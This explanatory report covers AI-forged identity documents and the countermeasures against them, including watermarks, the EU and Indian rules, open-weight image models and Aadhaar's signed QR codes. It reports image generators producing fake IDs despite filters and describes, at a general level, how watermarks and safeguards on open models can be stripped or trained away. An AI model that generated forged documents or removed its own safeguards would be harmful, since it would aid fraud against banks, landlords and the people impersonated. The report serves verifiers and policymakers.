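A provider can also mark the images it does produce, so that a bank or employer can later recognise them as AI-made. OpenAI uses two kinds of provenance mark. The first, which it has attached to images since 2024, is signed metadata, information in the image file that records which tool made it and when. This metadata follows an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), also known as Content Credentials. The second is SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind, which alters the image's pixels in a pattern that special software can detect.

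Metadata and watermarks compensate for each other's weaknesses. Metadata can hold a lot of detail, but it is easily lost. A screenshot omits it, and many websites and apps strip it when someone uploads or converts a picture. A watermark holds much less but is embedded in the pixels, so it can survive a screenshot or light editing. OpenAI explains in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it adopted SynthID in May 2026 for this reason, and concedes that "no detection method is foolproof".

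According to OpenAI's help page, heavy cropping or compression can still destroy the watermark. The page gives no detection rates for images, so it is unclear how often this happens. OpenAI does publish detection rates for its separate text watermark in all 24 official EU languages, from 42.2% for Romanian to 69.0% for Spanish at its normal strength.

A bank may not be able to rely on an image's metadata or watermark, because the picture it receives may have been altered or copied since it was generated. A fraudster who holds a fake up to a phone camera gives the bank a new photograph without the original file's metadata. Whether the watermark survives depends on the quality of that photograph. An injection attack offers a better chance of detection, since the bank may receive something close to the original file.

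### Who can read the marks

When GPT-4o's image generator launched in 2025, OpenAI had an internal tool for recognising its images, but The Decoder noted that it was unclear who used it or when. Since May 2026, anyone has been able to check an image for both marks by uploading it to a public OpenAI web page, and since July businesses have been able to connect their own software to the same check.

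A landlord with one suspicious payslip can therefore use OpenAI's checker for free. A bank with thousands of applications a day has a harder time, because OpenAI limits how many checks each organisation can run. OpenAI grants higher limits to newsrooms, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators, but says commercial fraud prevention is currently outside that programme, so the businesses with the most forged documents to check get only the standard allowance. OpenAI explains in its developer guide, *Content provenance*, that strict limits protect the checker from misuse. This makes some sense, because someone with unlimited checks could use them to learn how to remove the watermark, which the guide forbids.

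A positive result shows that one of OpenAI's tools processed the picture, but not that the tool generated it from scratch. A customer who asked ChatGPT to straighten or brighten a photo of a genuine licence could send the bank a marked image of a real document. The sensible response is to ask for a new photo taken through the bank's own app. OpenAI also advises pairing automated decisions with human review when the stakes are high. The mark won't help the bank find a forger, because it contains nothing about the user or the prompt.

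A negative result is much weaker evidence. OpenAI's checker does not detect other companies' images, a limitation that The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* stressed when the tool launched. It may also miss OpenAI's own images if they are old, heavily edited or made through a product that does not add marks. In the earlier hypothetical, 40 of every 100 forgers used hosted models. If all of those models added watermarks, 70% of the watermarks survived, and the bank could read every company's marks, it would still identify only 28 of the 100 forgeries. Checking for surviving marks is an inexpensive extra test, but a bank would be making a serious mistake if it accepted every unmarked picture.

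### The EU's marking duty

Marking is now also a legal duty in the European Union, where Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form. According to *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems put on the market on or after that date, while older systems had until 2 December. That delay comes from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

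The extra time has run out, so the duty now covers the generators most people already use as well as new ones. A provider that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The European Commission has issued guidelines and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and several other large providers have signed. Images already in circulation before August do not need marks, although the Commission recommends adding them where feasible, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A forger can therefore still use an unmarked passport image from 2025.

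Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that a provider can fully comply with the marking duty while the person looking at the picture learns nothing. Her example is a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat without knowing it is marked. In document fraud, this objection applies less to a bank than to a landlord. A bank already examines documents with software, so it could read the mark if it had access to the detectors. A landlord would have to suspect the document first and then know where to check it. The duty will also be hard to make effective for models that people download, since whoever runs the model controls the software that adds the mark.

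The Act does not require generators to refuse requests for false documents. On the day the marking deadline passed, a new EU ban took effect on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The ban does not cover forged identity papers. India has prohibited the generation of false documents, but in the EU a provider that generates a fake passport and marks it correctly has met its duty under Article 50(2).

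## Image models that anyone can download and run

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, gives up the power OpenAI has with ChatGPT to check requests and close accounts. It also loses control of the filters, which usually come as a separate program that whoever runs the model can choose not to use. Users can train the model further on their own pictures, which changes how it behaves. Someone with the weights and enough skill can remove any safeguard built into them. The developer can't correct a mistake afterwards either, because it can't withdraw every copy of a released model, as Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges.

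Developers have good reasons to publish weights anyway. A shop can adapt an open model to its own products, and a company that isn't allowed to send customers' photos to an outside provider can edit them on its own computers. Vinogradov also lists fraud research projects that used Stable Diffusion, an early open model, to draw portraits for fictitious identity cards or to strip personal details from sample documents. Other researchers could then train forgery detectors on the results.

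### The open models of late 2026

The main downloadable families are FLUX, from the German company Black Forest Labs, and Qwen-Image and Z-Image, both from Alibaba in China. Arena, a website that compares them with hosted models, shows visitors two pictures made from the same request, asks which they prefer, and uses the votes to rate the models much as chess players are rated. On 19 January 2026, Arena (2026) gave the top hosted model, from OpenAI, 1238 points and the top downloadable model, from the Chinese company Tencent, 1150. A gap of 88 points means that voters should prefer the hosted model's picture about 62% of the time.

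By May the gap had grown. CodeSOTA's *Arena · Text-to-Image* ranked a hosted Google model first with a score of 1266, while FLUX.2 dev, the strongest open model in the FLUX.2 series, scored 1150. With that difference, the Google model should win about 66% of the votes between the two.

The table combines those scores with others from lmlearning.cn's *Text-to-Image Arena 文生图模型排行榜* (2026), a Chinese copy of the ranking. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences permit almost any use, including commercial use.

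| Model | Developer | Licence | Arena score by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hosted model | Google | Weights not published | 1266 |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | Tencent | Tencent's community licence | 1151 |
| FLUX.2 dev | Black Forest Labs | Non-commercial | 1150 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Alibaba | Apache 2.0 | 1139 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | Alibaba | Apache 2.0 | 1083 |
| GLM-Image | Z.ai | MIT | 1013 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Alibaba | Research use; businesses need a separate licence | Released in September |
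| FLUX 3 Image Klein | Black Forest Labs | FLUX Kommunity License | Released in October |

The licence for Qwen-Image-2.1 is as described in gen-ai.news' report on its release (2026).

The two autumn models deserve the most attention, partly because they are so small. The first Qwen-Image, from Alibaba's AI team, had 20 billion parameters (Qwen, 2025). Its successor has 7 billion and can make a good picture in under 30 seconds on a powerful home graphics card, according to Martindale's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* (2026). FLUX 3 Image Klein has 5.6 billion. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) lists a minimum of 8 GB of graphics memory and a time of under nine seconds a picture on one common gaming card. By comparison, FLUX.2 dev needs about 64 GB at full size, or 18 to 20 GB when compressed, according to the University of Virginia's *image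 generation guide*.

Both developers also report better pictures. On Alibaba's own benchmark, Qwen-Image-2.1 ranked above Google's Nano Banana 2.0, a hosted model. In Black Forest Labs' internal tests, which left out OpenAI's and Google's models, Klein beat Qwen-Image-2.1 and two hosted models.

Hosted models kept improving too. In August, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported a gain of 91 points in text rendering over the company's previous model. On 3 December, Black Forest Labs released a faster and stronger model through its own service but offers the weights only to companies that buy a licence (*Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image*, 2026). The best hosted models are therefore probably still ahead of downloadable ones, but by a modest margin.

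Arena's voters choose the picture they like better, which is a poor test of how well a model makes documents. A payslip needs the right words in the right places, and open models still make spelling mistakes. *Refining Words in Pictures* reports that on a test of English text in images, Z.ai measured word accuracy of about 91% for its own GLM-Image, 87% for Z-Image and 86% for Qwen-Image-2512. If a model got 91% of words right and its mistakes were independent, it would get every word right in a 30-word document about once in 16 attempts. That is a small obstacle to someone who can keep generating images for free on their own computer.

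### What a document examiner noticed

Vinogradov's study, posted in January 2026, covers details that Arena's voters have no reason to check. He used unmodified models, as someone with little technical skill would. The open models included FLUX.2 dev, Z-Image-Turbo, Qwen's image editor and several versions of Stable Diffusion. He also used hosted models such as Google's Nano Banana Pro.

He began by asking the models for whole documents. Many of the results had meaningless letters, deformed hands holding the card, or a surface too clean for a card that had spent years in a wallet. The models also relied on clichés. Requests for a Californian licence kept producing bears, and requests that mentioned the United Kingdom produced Union Jacks.

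Next he gave ten models a clean picture of a card and had them place it in an ordinary scene, such as on a table. The scene could look natural while the card got worse. Letters changed shape, fine patterns disappeared, and sometimes the card was the wrong size for its surroundings.

He then had models insert a portrait, imitating laser engraving in one case and inkjet printing in another. The inkjet version lacked the tiny irregular dots that a real printer leaves. The models also changed areas they hadn't been told to change, including the security pattern behind the portrait and the small print around it. When he had them add a few lines of personal details, the new text didn't match the old in font, size, spacing or colour, and the models again altered nearby areas, leaving genuine text distorted.

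These unintended changes may be the study's most useful finding for a verifier. An examiner looks hardest at the name, photo and birth date, but a model that redraws the whole card can leave errors in a border or a line of small print that the forger never meant to alter. To notice them, the verifier needs a sharp photo of the card and a genuine card of the same type for comparison.

Vinogradov relied on his own judgement rather than a score, and argues that documents need to be judged by an examiner. People see faces every day and quickly notice a strange one, but few have studied a driving licence closely, so they overrate fakes that get the colours and layout right. He says this is why social media exaggerates the danger. But landlords are usually no better at judging a licence than the people posting on LinkedIn, so the same fakes could fool them.

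### Forty Albanian identity cards

Vinogradov left open whether further training would correct these faults. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a small test of this in *IDSPACE*. They were building software that produces fictitious identity documents in bulk, so that banks and government agencies can test fraud detectors without collecting real people's papers. To see whether an image generator could produce these documents, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, on 40 sample Albanian identity cards.

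Even the model's most plausible result got the fixed layout, lettering and security features wrong. The researchers also tried a version that redraws only one part of an existing card. It kept the layout better, but it often misspelled the new text, and the background shifted slightly.

They also gave a sample card to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-image-1, and asked for a close imitation with invented details. OpenAI's filters evidently let both requests through. GPT-4o rearranged some fields and left the old expiry date in place. GPT-image-1 replaced all the personal details but altered the background design enough for a person to notice. Neither model matched the size and style of the lettering.

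The software that Xie and colleagues built, which fills in a template as OnlyFake did, worked much better. When asked to tell the software's documents from the sample cards, GPT-4o was right 47% of the time without examples and at most 59% with them, while guessing would score about 50%. The researchers left out working barcodes so that nobody could use the documents to pass a check that scans barcodes.

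Their experiment is weak evidence about what a forger could do today. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was already four years old and poor at spelling when the training began. The researchers also needed documents accurate enough to replace real ones in a scientific test, a much higher standard than a hurried employer applies. The result suggests that a shortage of genuine samples can limit a forger, but Nazarenko dealt with that shortage by offering money for scans on Telegram.

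### Will the flaws last?

Neither study tested a picture against a working identity check, so neither can show how often one would pass. Their results also go out of date quickly as models improve. In Black Forest Labs' own ratings, Klein scored 91 points above an open FLUX.2 model with more parameters, which means people should prefer Klein's pictures about 63% of the time. The company's hosted service also offers an editing feature that preserves everything outside the edited area exactly, which is aimed at the fault Vinogradov kept finding.

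Some of Vinogradov's other findings may hold up longer. Advertisers and shops want correct spelling and clean edits, so developers have a commercial reason to fix those problems. Few customers want convincing laser engraving or microprint, and better Arena scores are not evidence that models are improving at either. Models might still improve at them as a side effect of training on sharper pictures. Five months after his study, AI or Not's graders found no noticeable defects in some fake IDs, although those IDs came from hosted models and the graders may have been less demanding than he was.

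Verifiers shouldn't rely on the remaining flaws, because a poor photo can hide them. Blur and compression remove most of the difference between images from a 2026 model and a 2022 one, and between those from hosted and open models. If a bank accepts such photos, a forger refused by ChatGPT loses little by switching to an open model.

### What the developer of an open model can still do

Developers can make an open model harder to misuse before they publish it. Black Forest Labs has described its precautions in some detail, and they focus on sexual images of children and of people who have not consented.

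The first safeguard is to filter the training pictures, removing known abuse material and several kinds of pornography. A similar filter could remove pictures of passports and licences, and the IDSPACE experiment suggests that teaching a model a document it has never seen takes more than a few dozen examples. Filtering would do less against altered documents, because someone editing a card supplies a picture of it with the request. The model would still need to learn faces, small print and plastic cards for honest uses.

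The company then trains the model to avoid forbidden images. Before releasing the FLUX.2 models, it hired the firm Cinder to attack them with about 3,800 prompts. Black Forest Labs reports that its training cut successful attacks by between 77% and 98%, and that its models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open models, including some from Alibaba and Tencent. Black Forest Labs paid for the comparison, which did not cover forged documents. According to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026), the company used the same approach for FLUX 3 Image Klein, and Cinder tested both published versions.

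These results are for the models as released. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that Cinder's test could not directly measure whether the safeguards survive further training. It expects removing them to take more expertise, data and computing power than with other models. That forecast is plausible, but the company has a commercial interest in open releases. Someone would also only have to remove the safeguards once, because anyone can share a modified model. Black Forest Labs asks websites to take down misuse of its models and notes that Hugging Face and CivitAI, two large sites for sharing models, are improving their moderation. Takedowns can make a modified copy harder to find, but they can't delete it from people's computers.

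Watermarks have a similar weakness. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, the company's code for running the smaller FLUX.2 models includes an example watermark. The watermark isn't in the model's weights, so a user who runs the model with other software won't get it. Developers can instead train a model to watermark every picture itself, but further training could weaken that too. Signed metadata is more dependable on Black Forest Labs' hosted service, which adds it to every image a customer downloads.

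Licences restrict businesses more than forgers. Users of the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 klein must filter or review its images, while Black Forest Labs only encourages this for the 4-billion version, which carries the Apache licence. The smaller model's page forbids fraudulent content but also states that nothing on the page changes the licence, so the ban looks more like advice. Hugging Face counted more than 229,000 downloads of that model in a month. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* require companies that buy a commercial licence for certain larger FLUX models to maintain content filters. That could stop some forgeries, since many people use open models through other people's websites, and reputable websites would not want to lose their contracts.

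A developer can also delay releasing a model's weights. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) announced limited early access on 23 July, and the company published the weights of the smaller Klein version 12 weeks later. Such a delay gives verifiers time to prepare if they know what is coming and use the time. Its benefit also depends on competitors. Alibaba released Qwen-Image-2.1 during those 12 weeks, so a strong open image model was already available before Klein appeared. A developer that withheld its weights indefinitely would keep its own model out of forgers' hands but do little to reduce what they could make.

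### What one good-enough model does to refusals

A forger blocked by hosted image generators needs only one unrestricted model that can satisfy the intended verifier, even if it is worse than the best hosted model. The open models of 2026 are probably good enough to fool a landlord who glances at a payslip on a phone, but no image model is good enough to fool a bank that reads the chip in a passport.

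Refusals by hosted models therefore add the most protection when a verifier looks closely enough to reject an open model's picture but would accept a better one from a hosted model. That range of scrutiny is probably narrow because the gap in quality is small, and it shrinks each time an open model catches up. A verifier can't count on staying within it, and would do better to require evidence that isn't in the picture.

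Inconvenience also limits switching to open models. In the earlier hypothetical, refusals blocked 36 of 100 forgers, and half of those moved to an open model, leaving 18 forgeries prevented. If switching became so easy that 90% moved, refusals would prevent about four. Smaller models make switching easier because more people already own a computer that can run them. Websites that run an open model without filters for any visitor would also make it easier, since their users would need no technical skill.

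Running a model at home still requires a suitable graphics card, a download of several gigabytes and the patience to install the software. These requirements probably put off some casual forgers after a refusal. Nobody has measured how many people give up at that point, so the 50% and 90% in the example are guesses, and the value of refusals depends heavily on which is closer to the truth.

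## India: a signed code on the identity card and a ban on generating false documents

India has tried both defences on the same documents. Since 2018 its identity authority has put a digitally signed code on the national identity card, so a verifier with a phone can detect invented or altered cards. Since February 2026 the government has also required online services to stop users from generating false documents.

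The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) issues the national identity card, Aadhaar, and more than a billion people have an Aadhaar number. Many Indians also have a PAN card, which shows the Permanent Account Number they use for tax. Hotels, phone shops, lenders and courts accept these cards as proof of identity, often after only a glance.

### Fake cards from Nano Banana Pro

In November 2025, Google added an image generator called Nano Banana Pro to its Gemini app. Within days, Harveen Singh Chadha of the Indian company Sarvam AI had used it to make an Aadhaar card and a PAN card for an invented person, "Twitterpreet Singh", and posted the results, according to NDTV's *Bengaluru Techie Flags AI Misuse After Creating Fake Aadhaar, PAN Cards* (2025). The cards looked genuine apart from a small Gemini logo in the corner, which anyone could remove with another editing app, according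 to Deccan Herald. The SynthID watermark is harder to remove, but a hotel receptionist holding a printed card is unlikely to check for it.

Google soon changed Gemini's behaviour. When Deccan Herald asked for a PAN card for Bruce Wayne, Gemini refused, saying it could not create official documents even for fictional characters. No Indian rule yet required that refusal. Google had plenty of warning, because ChatGPT had gone through the same sequence seven months earlier, including the fake Indian cards. The fix seems to have been incomplete, since Gemini was still among the five generators that produced IDs with no noticeable defects in AI or Not's June 2026 audit.

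The OECD's *Google's AI Tool Sparks Identity Fraud Fears in India*, an AI-written entry in an incident database, classifies the episode as a hazard because no harm was reported. Like Musielak's passport, the cards were a demonstration and were not tested against any real check. An Aadhaar card does, however, carry a signed code, which gives the person checking it better evidence than the card's appearance.

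### How the signed code works

Older Aadhaar letters carried a QR code that held the person's details but nothing to show who had written them. The newer Secure QR Code holds a reference number, name, gender, birth date, mobile number, address and photograph, followed by a 2048-bit digital signature, according to UIDAI's *Secure QR Code Reader*. The newer code appears on the paper letter, on the plastic card and in UIDAI's apps.

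To make the signature, UIDAI first runs the data through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same hash, but changing any detail of the data gives a different one. UIDAI then combines the hash with its private key, a secret number that only it holds, to produce the signature. Anyone can then use the matching public key, which UIDAI publishes, to recover the hash from the signature.

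The phone or scanner checking the card hashes the data in the code and uses the public key to recover the hash that UIDAI signed. If the two match, the data came from UIDAI and nobody has altered them since.

A toy example with small numbers shows why a one-letter change fails. Suppose the code holds only a name, Asha Rao. The toy hash numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, adds them up, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. The private key is 7, so UIDAI raises the hash to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder as the signature. The public key is 3, so the code reader cubes the signature, divides by 33 and should get the hash back as the remainder. A forger changes the name in the code to Usha Rao and keeps the old signature.

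| Step | Code as issued | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the code | ASHA RAO | USHA RAO |
| Sum of the letters | 63 | 83 |
| Hash (remainder after dividing by 33) | 30 | 17 |
| Signature in the code | 24 | 24, copied from the original |
| Signature cubed, remainder after dividing by 33 | 30 | 30 |
| Result | 30 matches 30, so the reader accepts it | 30 does not match 17, so the reader rejects it |

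The correct signature for Usha Rao would be 8, because 8 cubed is 512, which leaves 17 when divided by 33. UIDAI can calculate this at once with the private key. In this example, a forger without the key could find the signature by trying every number up to 32. A real 2048-bit signature has more than 600 digits, which is too many to guess, and no publicly known method can work out a private key of that length from the public one. Real hash functions are also much stricter than the toy one, which gives the same result if two letters are swapped.

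The check depends on the reader using the right public key. UIDAI also offers a signed file that people can download and send to a bank or employer. UIDAI's *Offline Aadhaar Data Verification Service*, which explains the file, tells the recipient to validate it with the public key attached to it. Following that instruction literally would be a mistake, because a forger could create a new pair of keys, sign invented details with the private key and attach the public one, and the file would pass. The recipient has to confirm that the attached key is the one UIDAI publishes, as UIDAI's own apps should do automatically.

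Checking the code doesn't require a connection to UIDAI's central database. A guard can scan a card where there is no phone signal, and UIDAI doesn't learn which hotels or clinics a person has visited. But the code only proves what was on record when UIDAI issued it, so a scan can't show that the holder has since moved or died, which a live look-up might.

### What a scan catches

Forgers can copy the look of a signed code without including the signature. In July 2026, Delhi police arrested two men over a website, bkprint.in, that sold forged Aadhaar cards, voter cards and birth certificates. According to The Pioneer's *2 booked for running inter-State racket involving fake Government ID documents* (2026), investigators opened an account, paid 100 rupees (a little over a dollar), typed in invented details, uploaded a photograph and received the cards. The QR code on the Aadhaar card held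 only the details the investigators had typed.

Such a code could fool someone who scans it with an ordinary phone camera, since the details on the screen would match those on the card, but UIDAI's reader would display "not verified". A verifier therefore has to scan codes routinely, use the right app, and know what to compare once the app has accepted the code.

| What the forger presents | What UIDAI's reader shows | What the verifier still has to do |
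|---|---|---|
| An invented card with a drawn or home-made code | No valid signature | Reject it |
| A genuine card with the printed name or birth date changed | A valid code with the original details | Compare the screen with the print |
| A genuine card with the printed portrait swapped | A valid code with the original portrait | Compare the screen with the person |
| A copy of someone else's card | A valid code with the owner's portrait | Compare the screen with the person |
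| A genuine card obtained with false papers | A valid code with false details | Nothing at the desk will reveal it |

The second and third rows describe alterations that an image generator can now make in seconds. A verifier who scans the card, sees a green tick and hands it back will miss both. The signature covers the data in the code but not the printed details, so the safest habit is to ignore the print and rely on the details on the screen.

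### Verifiers who look instead of scanning

UIDAI's own *Aadhaar offline verification Handbook* (2026) describes how little scanning goes on. It says that housing complexes largely rely on looking at the identity cards of domestic workers and delivery staff, and that some non-bank lenders use software to read the text off a picture of an Aadhaar card. The software is quick, but it accepts whatever the picture shows, so it would pass a well-spelled forgery and would not read a valid signature.

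Even courts have had trouble with fake Aadhaar cards. Star of Mysore's *Fake Aadhaar card used to secure bail; case booked* (2026) reports that the chief administrative officer of a district court complained to police that someone had used a fake card to get an accused man released. Less than two weeks later, Deccan Chronicle's *Udupi* (2026) reported two arrests over an allegedly forged Aadhaar in a bail case at another court in the same state. Scanning the code at the counter should have exposed the cards if the forgers had invented or altered them, but it would have been less useful if they had borrowed a real person's card.

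The customers of a Hyderabad photocopy shop apparently also expected little scrutiny. Police accuse the owner, who left school in class 7, of using online software to alter Aadhaar and PAN cards for people seeking jobs, SIM cards and places on government schemes, according to Rediff's *How A Class 7 Dropout Forged Aadhaar, PAN Cards For Easy Money* (2026). The alleged method required no rare skill or powerful AI model, but it depended on employers and phone shops not scanning the cards.

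UIDAI's reader apps are also free, and anyone may scan the QR code without registering. So the most likely obstacles to scanning are habit, ignorance of the app, and a lack of consequences for the verifier. A hotel that accepts a false card may never find out, and usually someone else bears the loss.

Forgers can also avoid the signature check by submitting a different document, such as an unsigned licence, if the verifier accepts it in place of Aadhaar. In 2018, UIDAI wrote that someone examining a PAN card or passport "has no technological means to verify the authenticity of the document" and must trust whoever presents it. Newer PAN cards carry QR codes and newer passports have chips, but older ones remain in circulation. Aadhaar has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its older letters are still in use and a forger could imitate one. UIDAI's answer is that holders of old letters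 can get a new code from its website or app, which an honest customer can do in a few minutes.

### A copied code is still valid

A digital signature doesn't distinguish an original from a copy. A QR code holds the same data in a photograph as on the card, so anyone with a picture of a genuine Aadhaar card has a code that will validate. The Amsterdam fraudster who collected identity documents through an advert for a flat would also have collected valid codes if the documents had carried them.

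The photograph inside the code is meant to deal with this by showing the true owner. It has to be tiny, because the largest standard QR code holds just under 3,000 bytes and must also fit the name, the address and a 256-byte signature. A small, compressed portrait is enough to expose a fraudster of a different age or sex, but perhaps not one who picked a victim with a similar face. UIDAI's reader also lets the verifier type in the customer's mobile number to check it against the one on record. A fraudster who has the victim's card may have the number too, so a verifier would do better to send a message to that number and ask the customer to read it out.

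UIDAI's new Aadhaar app, launched in January 2026, also stops fraudsters from reusing a picture of a card, because the verifier receives a signed record from the app on the owner's phone. The verifier displays a QR code, and the customer scans it with the app and chooses which details to share. A cinema could learn that someone is an adult without seeing their address. The verifier can ask for a face check, where the app compares the customer with the owner's photo. UIDAI includes this check in its example of an office entrance but not in its example of a delivery worker at the gate of a housing complex. Without it, the guard has to compare faces or trust that the worker hasn't borrowed someone else's phone.

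Any organisation that needs to check identities may use offline verification if the customer consents. To receive records from the app, it must register with UIDAI and supply its incorporation papers, details of its computer systems and a declaration that its purpose is lawful. At least 100 organisations registered within three months, which Digital India called a milestone in a government notice, *100 Entities Onboard to use Aadhaar-Based Offline Verification*. That is a small number for a country with so many banks, employers, hotels and hospitals, although a single large taxi or delivery company could account for many checks. The count also excludes organisations that only scan the printed code. The share of Aadhaar cards that verifiers scan would be a better measure, because the signature only protects against forgery if someone checks it.

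### Valid signatures on false statements

A successful scan shows only that the issuer signed the data. The European Union's COVID certificates showed this weakness in 2021. Each country's health system signed QR codes containing a person's name, birth date and vaccination, test or recovery record, and apps across the EU used public keys to check the signatures. In late October, certificates in the name of Adolf Hitler began circulating online, and the apps accepted them.

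Many people first suspected that someone had stolen a country's private key. The European Commission said at the time that the keys were safe, and that someone with access to a national issuing system, or someone misusing that access, had created the certificates. If so, the signatures worked as designed, because an authorised system had signed what someone typed into it.

Two German security researchers had exposed a similar weakness that July. They invented a pharmacy, registered it on the portal pharmacists used to issue certificates, and obtained valid ones. The pharmacists' association suspended the service while it checked who else had access. In Italy, police arrested health workers accused of only pretending to vaccinate people, who would then have received valid certificates for vaccinations that never happened. The Hitler certificates were easy to notice because the name was absurd,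 but a false certificate in the customer's own name would have raised no suspicion at a restaurant door.

Bad certificates are also awkward to withdraw. If the issuer cancels the key that signed them, every legitimate certificate signed with that key fails too. The issuer can block individual certificates instead, but then each checking app needs an up-to-date list of blocked certificates, and an app that works offline keeps accepting a blocked certificate until it next downloads the list.

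Aadhaar faces the same risk when people enrol or update their details. Delhi police warned that buyers could use the papers sold on bkprint.in, which included birth and residence certificates, to obtain genuine government documents. A forged birth certificate that gets past an enrolment clerk could become an Aadhaar record with a valid signature. The signed code moves much of the work of detecting forgeries from receptionists at thousands of hotels to the issuer's staff, which helps only if the staff check papers more carefully.

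### What the 2026 rules prohibit

India's second defence is an amendment to its IT Rules, which set out what online services must do to avoid liability for their users' conduct. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published the amendment on 10 February 2026, and it took effect ten days later.

According to the official text (MeitY, 2026), the amendment covers any intermediary whose service "may enable, permit, or facilitate" the making or sharing of synthetically generated information, meaning audio or visual material made or altered by computer so that it appears real. The service must use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop users from creating or sharing such material if it breaks any Indian law. The amendment lists four kinds of prohibited material, including material that results in "any false document or false electronic record". Permitted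 synthetic material must carry a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata that identifies the service used to make it.

This goes beyond the EU's marking duty because the provider must try to prevent fake passports from being made. The definition is also technology-neutral, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co's summary, *Meity Notifies The IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026), so an online photo editor used to change a birth date could fall under it even without AI.

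The rules are less clear about which documents they protect. Under the definition, the material must also depict a person or event that people are likely to take for real. An identity card with a portrait fits that fairly well. An electricity bill or a till receipt shows no person, so one would have to argue that it depicts an event, such as a purchase or a month's supply. The rules make an exception for preparing documents in good faith, which doesn't apply if the result is a false document. But a false bill would still have to meet the main definition to be covered.

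The ministry takes a broader view. In its published FAQs, as summarised in Nishith Desai Associates' *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026), it treats fake certificates, fake official letters and forged IDs as unlawful synthetic material, but excludes pure text. The rules would therefore not cover a landlord's reference typed by a chatbot, but might cover a picture of the same letter. A court could read the definition more narrowly.

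The rules don't define "false document" either. India's penal code does, and it requires the maker to act dishonestly or fraudulently. Under that test a film prop is not a false document, but a provider that can't tell props from forgeries and wants to be safe will refuse to generate either. Gemini, for example, refused to make a PAN card for Bruce Wayne.

A provider that fails in this duty risks losing its "safe harbour", the legal protection that stops courts from holding an online service responsible for what its users do. It doesn't face a fixed fine like those in the EU. Users face more immediate consequences, and services must warn them that making prohibited material can lead to account suspension, a report to the authorities where the law requires one, and disclosure of their identity to a victim who complains. The warning about account suspension goes further than OpenAI's published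 safeguards against forged documents.

### Who is bound and what is out of reach

The duty falls on an "intermediary", which Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* describes as a person who receives, stores or sends information for someone else. That plainly includes social networks. The October 2025 draft covered only services that let people create or alter synthetic material. Nishith Desai Associates observe that the final text adds services for sharing it, which could include messaging apps and cloud storage. According to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026), social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask users whether each upload is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer.

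It is harder to settle whether the company behind an image generator is an intermediary, because its own model makes the picture and it doesn't just pass on a user's. But the official text requires services to warn users against "directing, instructing or otherwise causing" their computers to make unlawful material, which sounds very much like prompting ChatGPT or Gemini. The ministry therefore probably meant to include hosted generators, and a provider with many Indian users would be taking a risk by assuming otherwise.

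If the duty does reach generators, it is much more useful against forgery than a duty on social networks alone. Forgers rarely post fake Aadhaar cards publicly. They email or upload the card to one hotel or lender, or hand over a printout, so it never passes through a social network's filters. Chadha's cards appeared on X because he wanted people to see them.

The rules don't apply to an open-weight model on someone's own computer, or to ordinary editing software in a photocopy shop. They might apply to a website that offers such a model to visitors, though the operator could be abroad. Their wording covers bkprint.in, but a duty to prevent forgery has little practical effect on people whose business is selling forgeries. The site was still openly taking orders more than four months after the rules took effect.

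### How the rules have worked so far

The known cases are prosecutions of people accused of forgery. The government doesn't appear to have publicly penalised any image generator under the false-document clause. Police found bkprint.in by monitoring social media, then posed as customers, much as the FBI did with OnlyFake. Other laws had long allowed Indian police to do that.

In September 2026, police in Mumbai told a court that a man they had arrested at a luxury mall had used ChatGPT to fabricate an identity card from the Prime Minister's Office, according to The New Indian Express' *Mumbai man held over fake PMO ID card used ChatGPT* (2026). If that is true, and if he made the card after 20 February, a hosted generator produced a false government document while the ban was in force. That alone wouldn't prove that OpenAI broke the rules, which require only reasonable measures. Aadhaar's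 signed code wouldn't have helped anyone check the card either. Few people know what a genuine card from that office looks like, so a forger hardly needs to be accurate.

Enforcement against services is better suited to removing material that is already public. The amendment cut the time for obeying a court or government removal order from 36 hours to three. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) describes a central government portal, Sahyog, through which many agencies and state governments can send such notices with little transparency. A three-hour deadline can limit the spread of a fake video, but it does not help with a forged card sent privately to one lender. The government would need to test generators, as AI or Not did, to find out whether their refusals work.

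### WITNESS's objections

WITNESS's *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) is the most detailed criticism of the amendment. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that has worked on synthetic media for nearly a decade, supports regulation in principle and submitted comments on the draft. It welcomed several changes, including the exclusion of routine editing.

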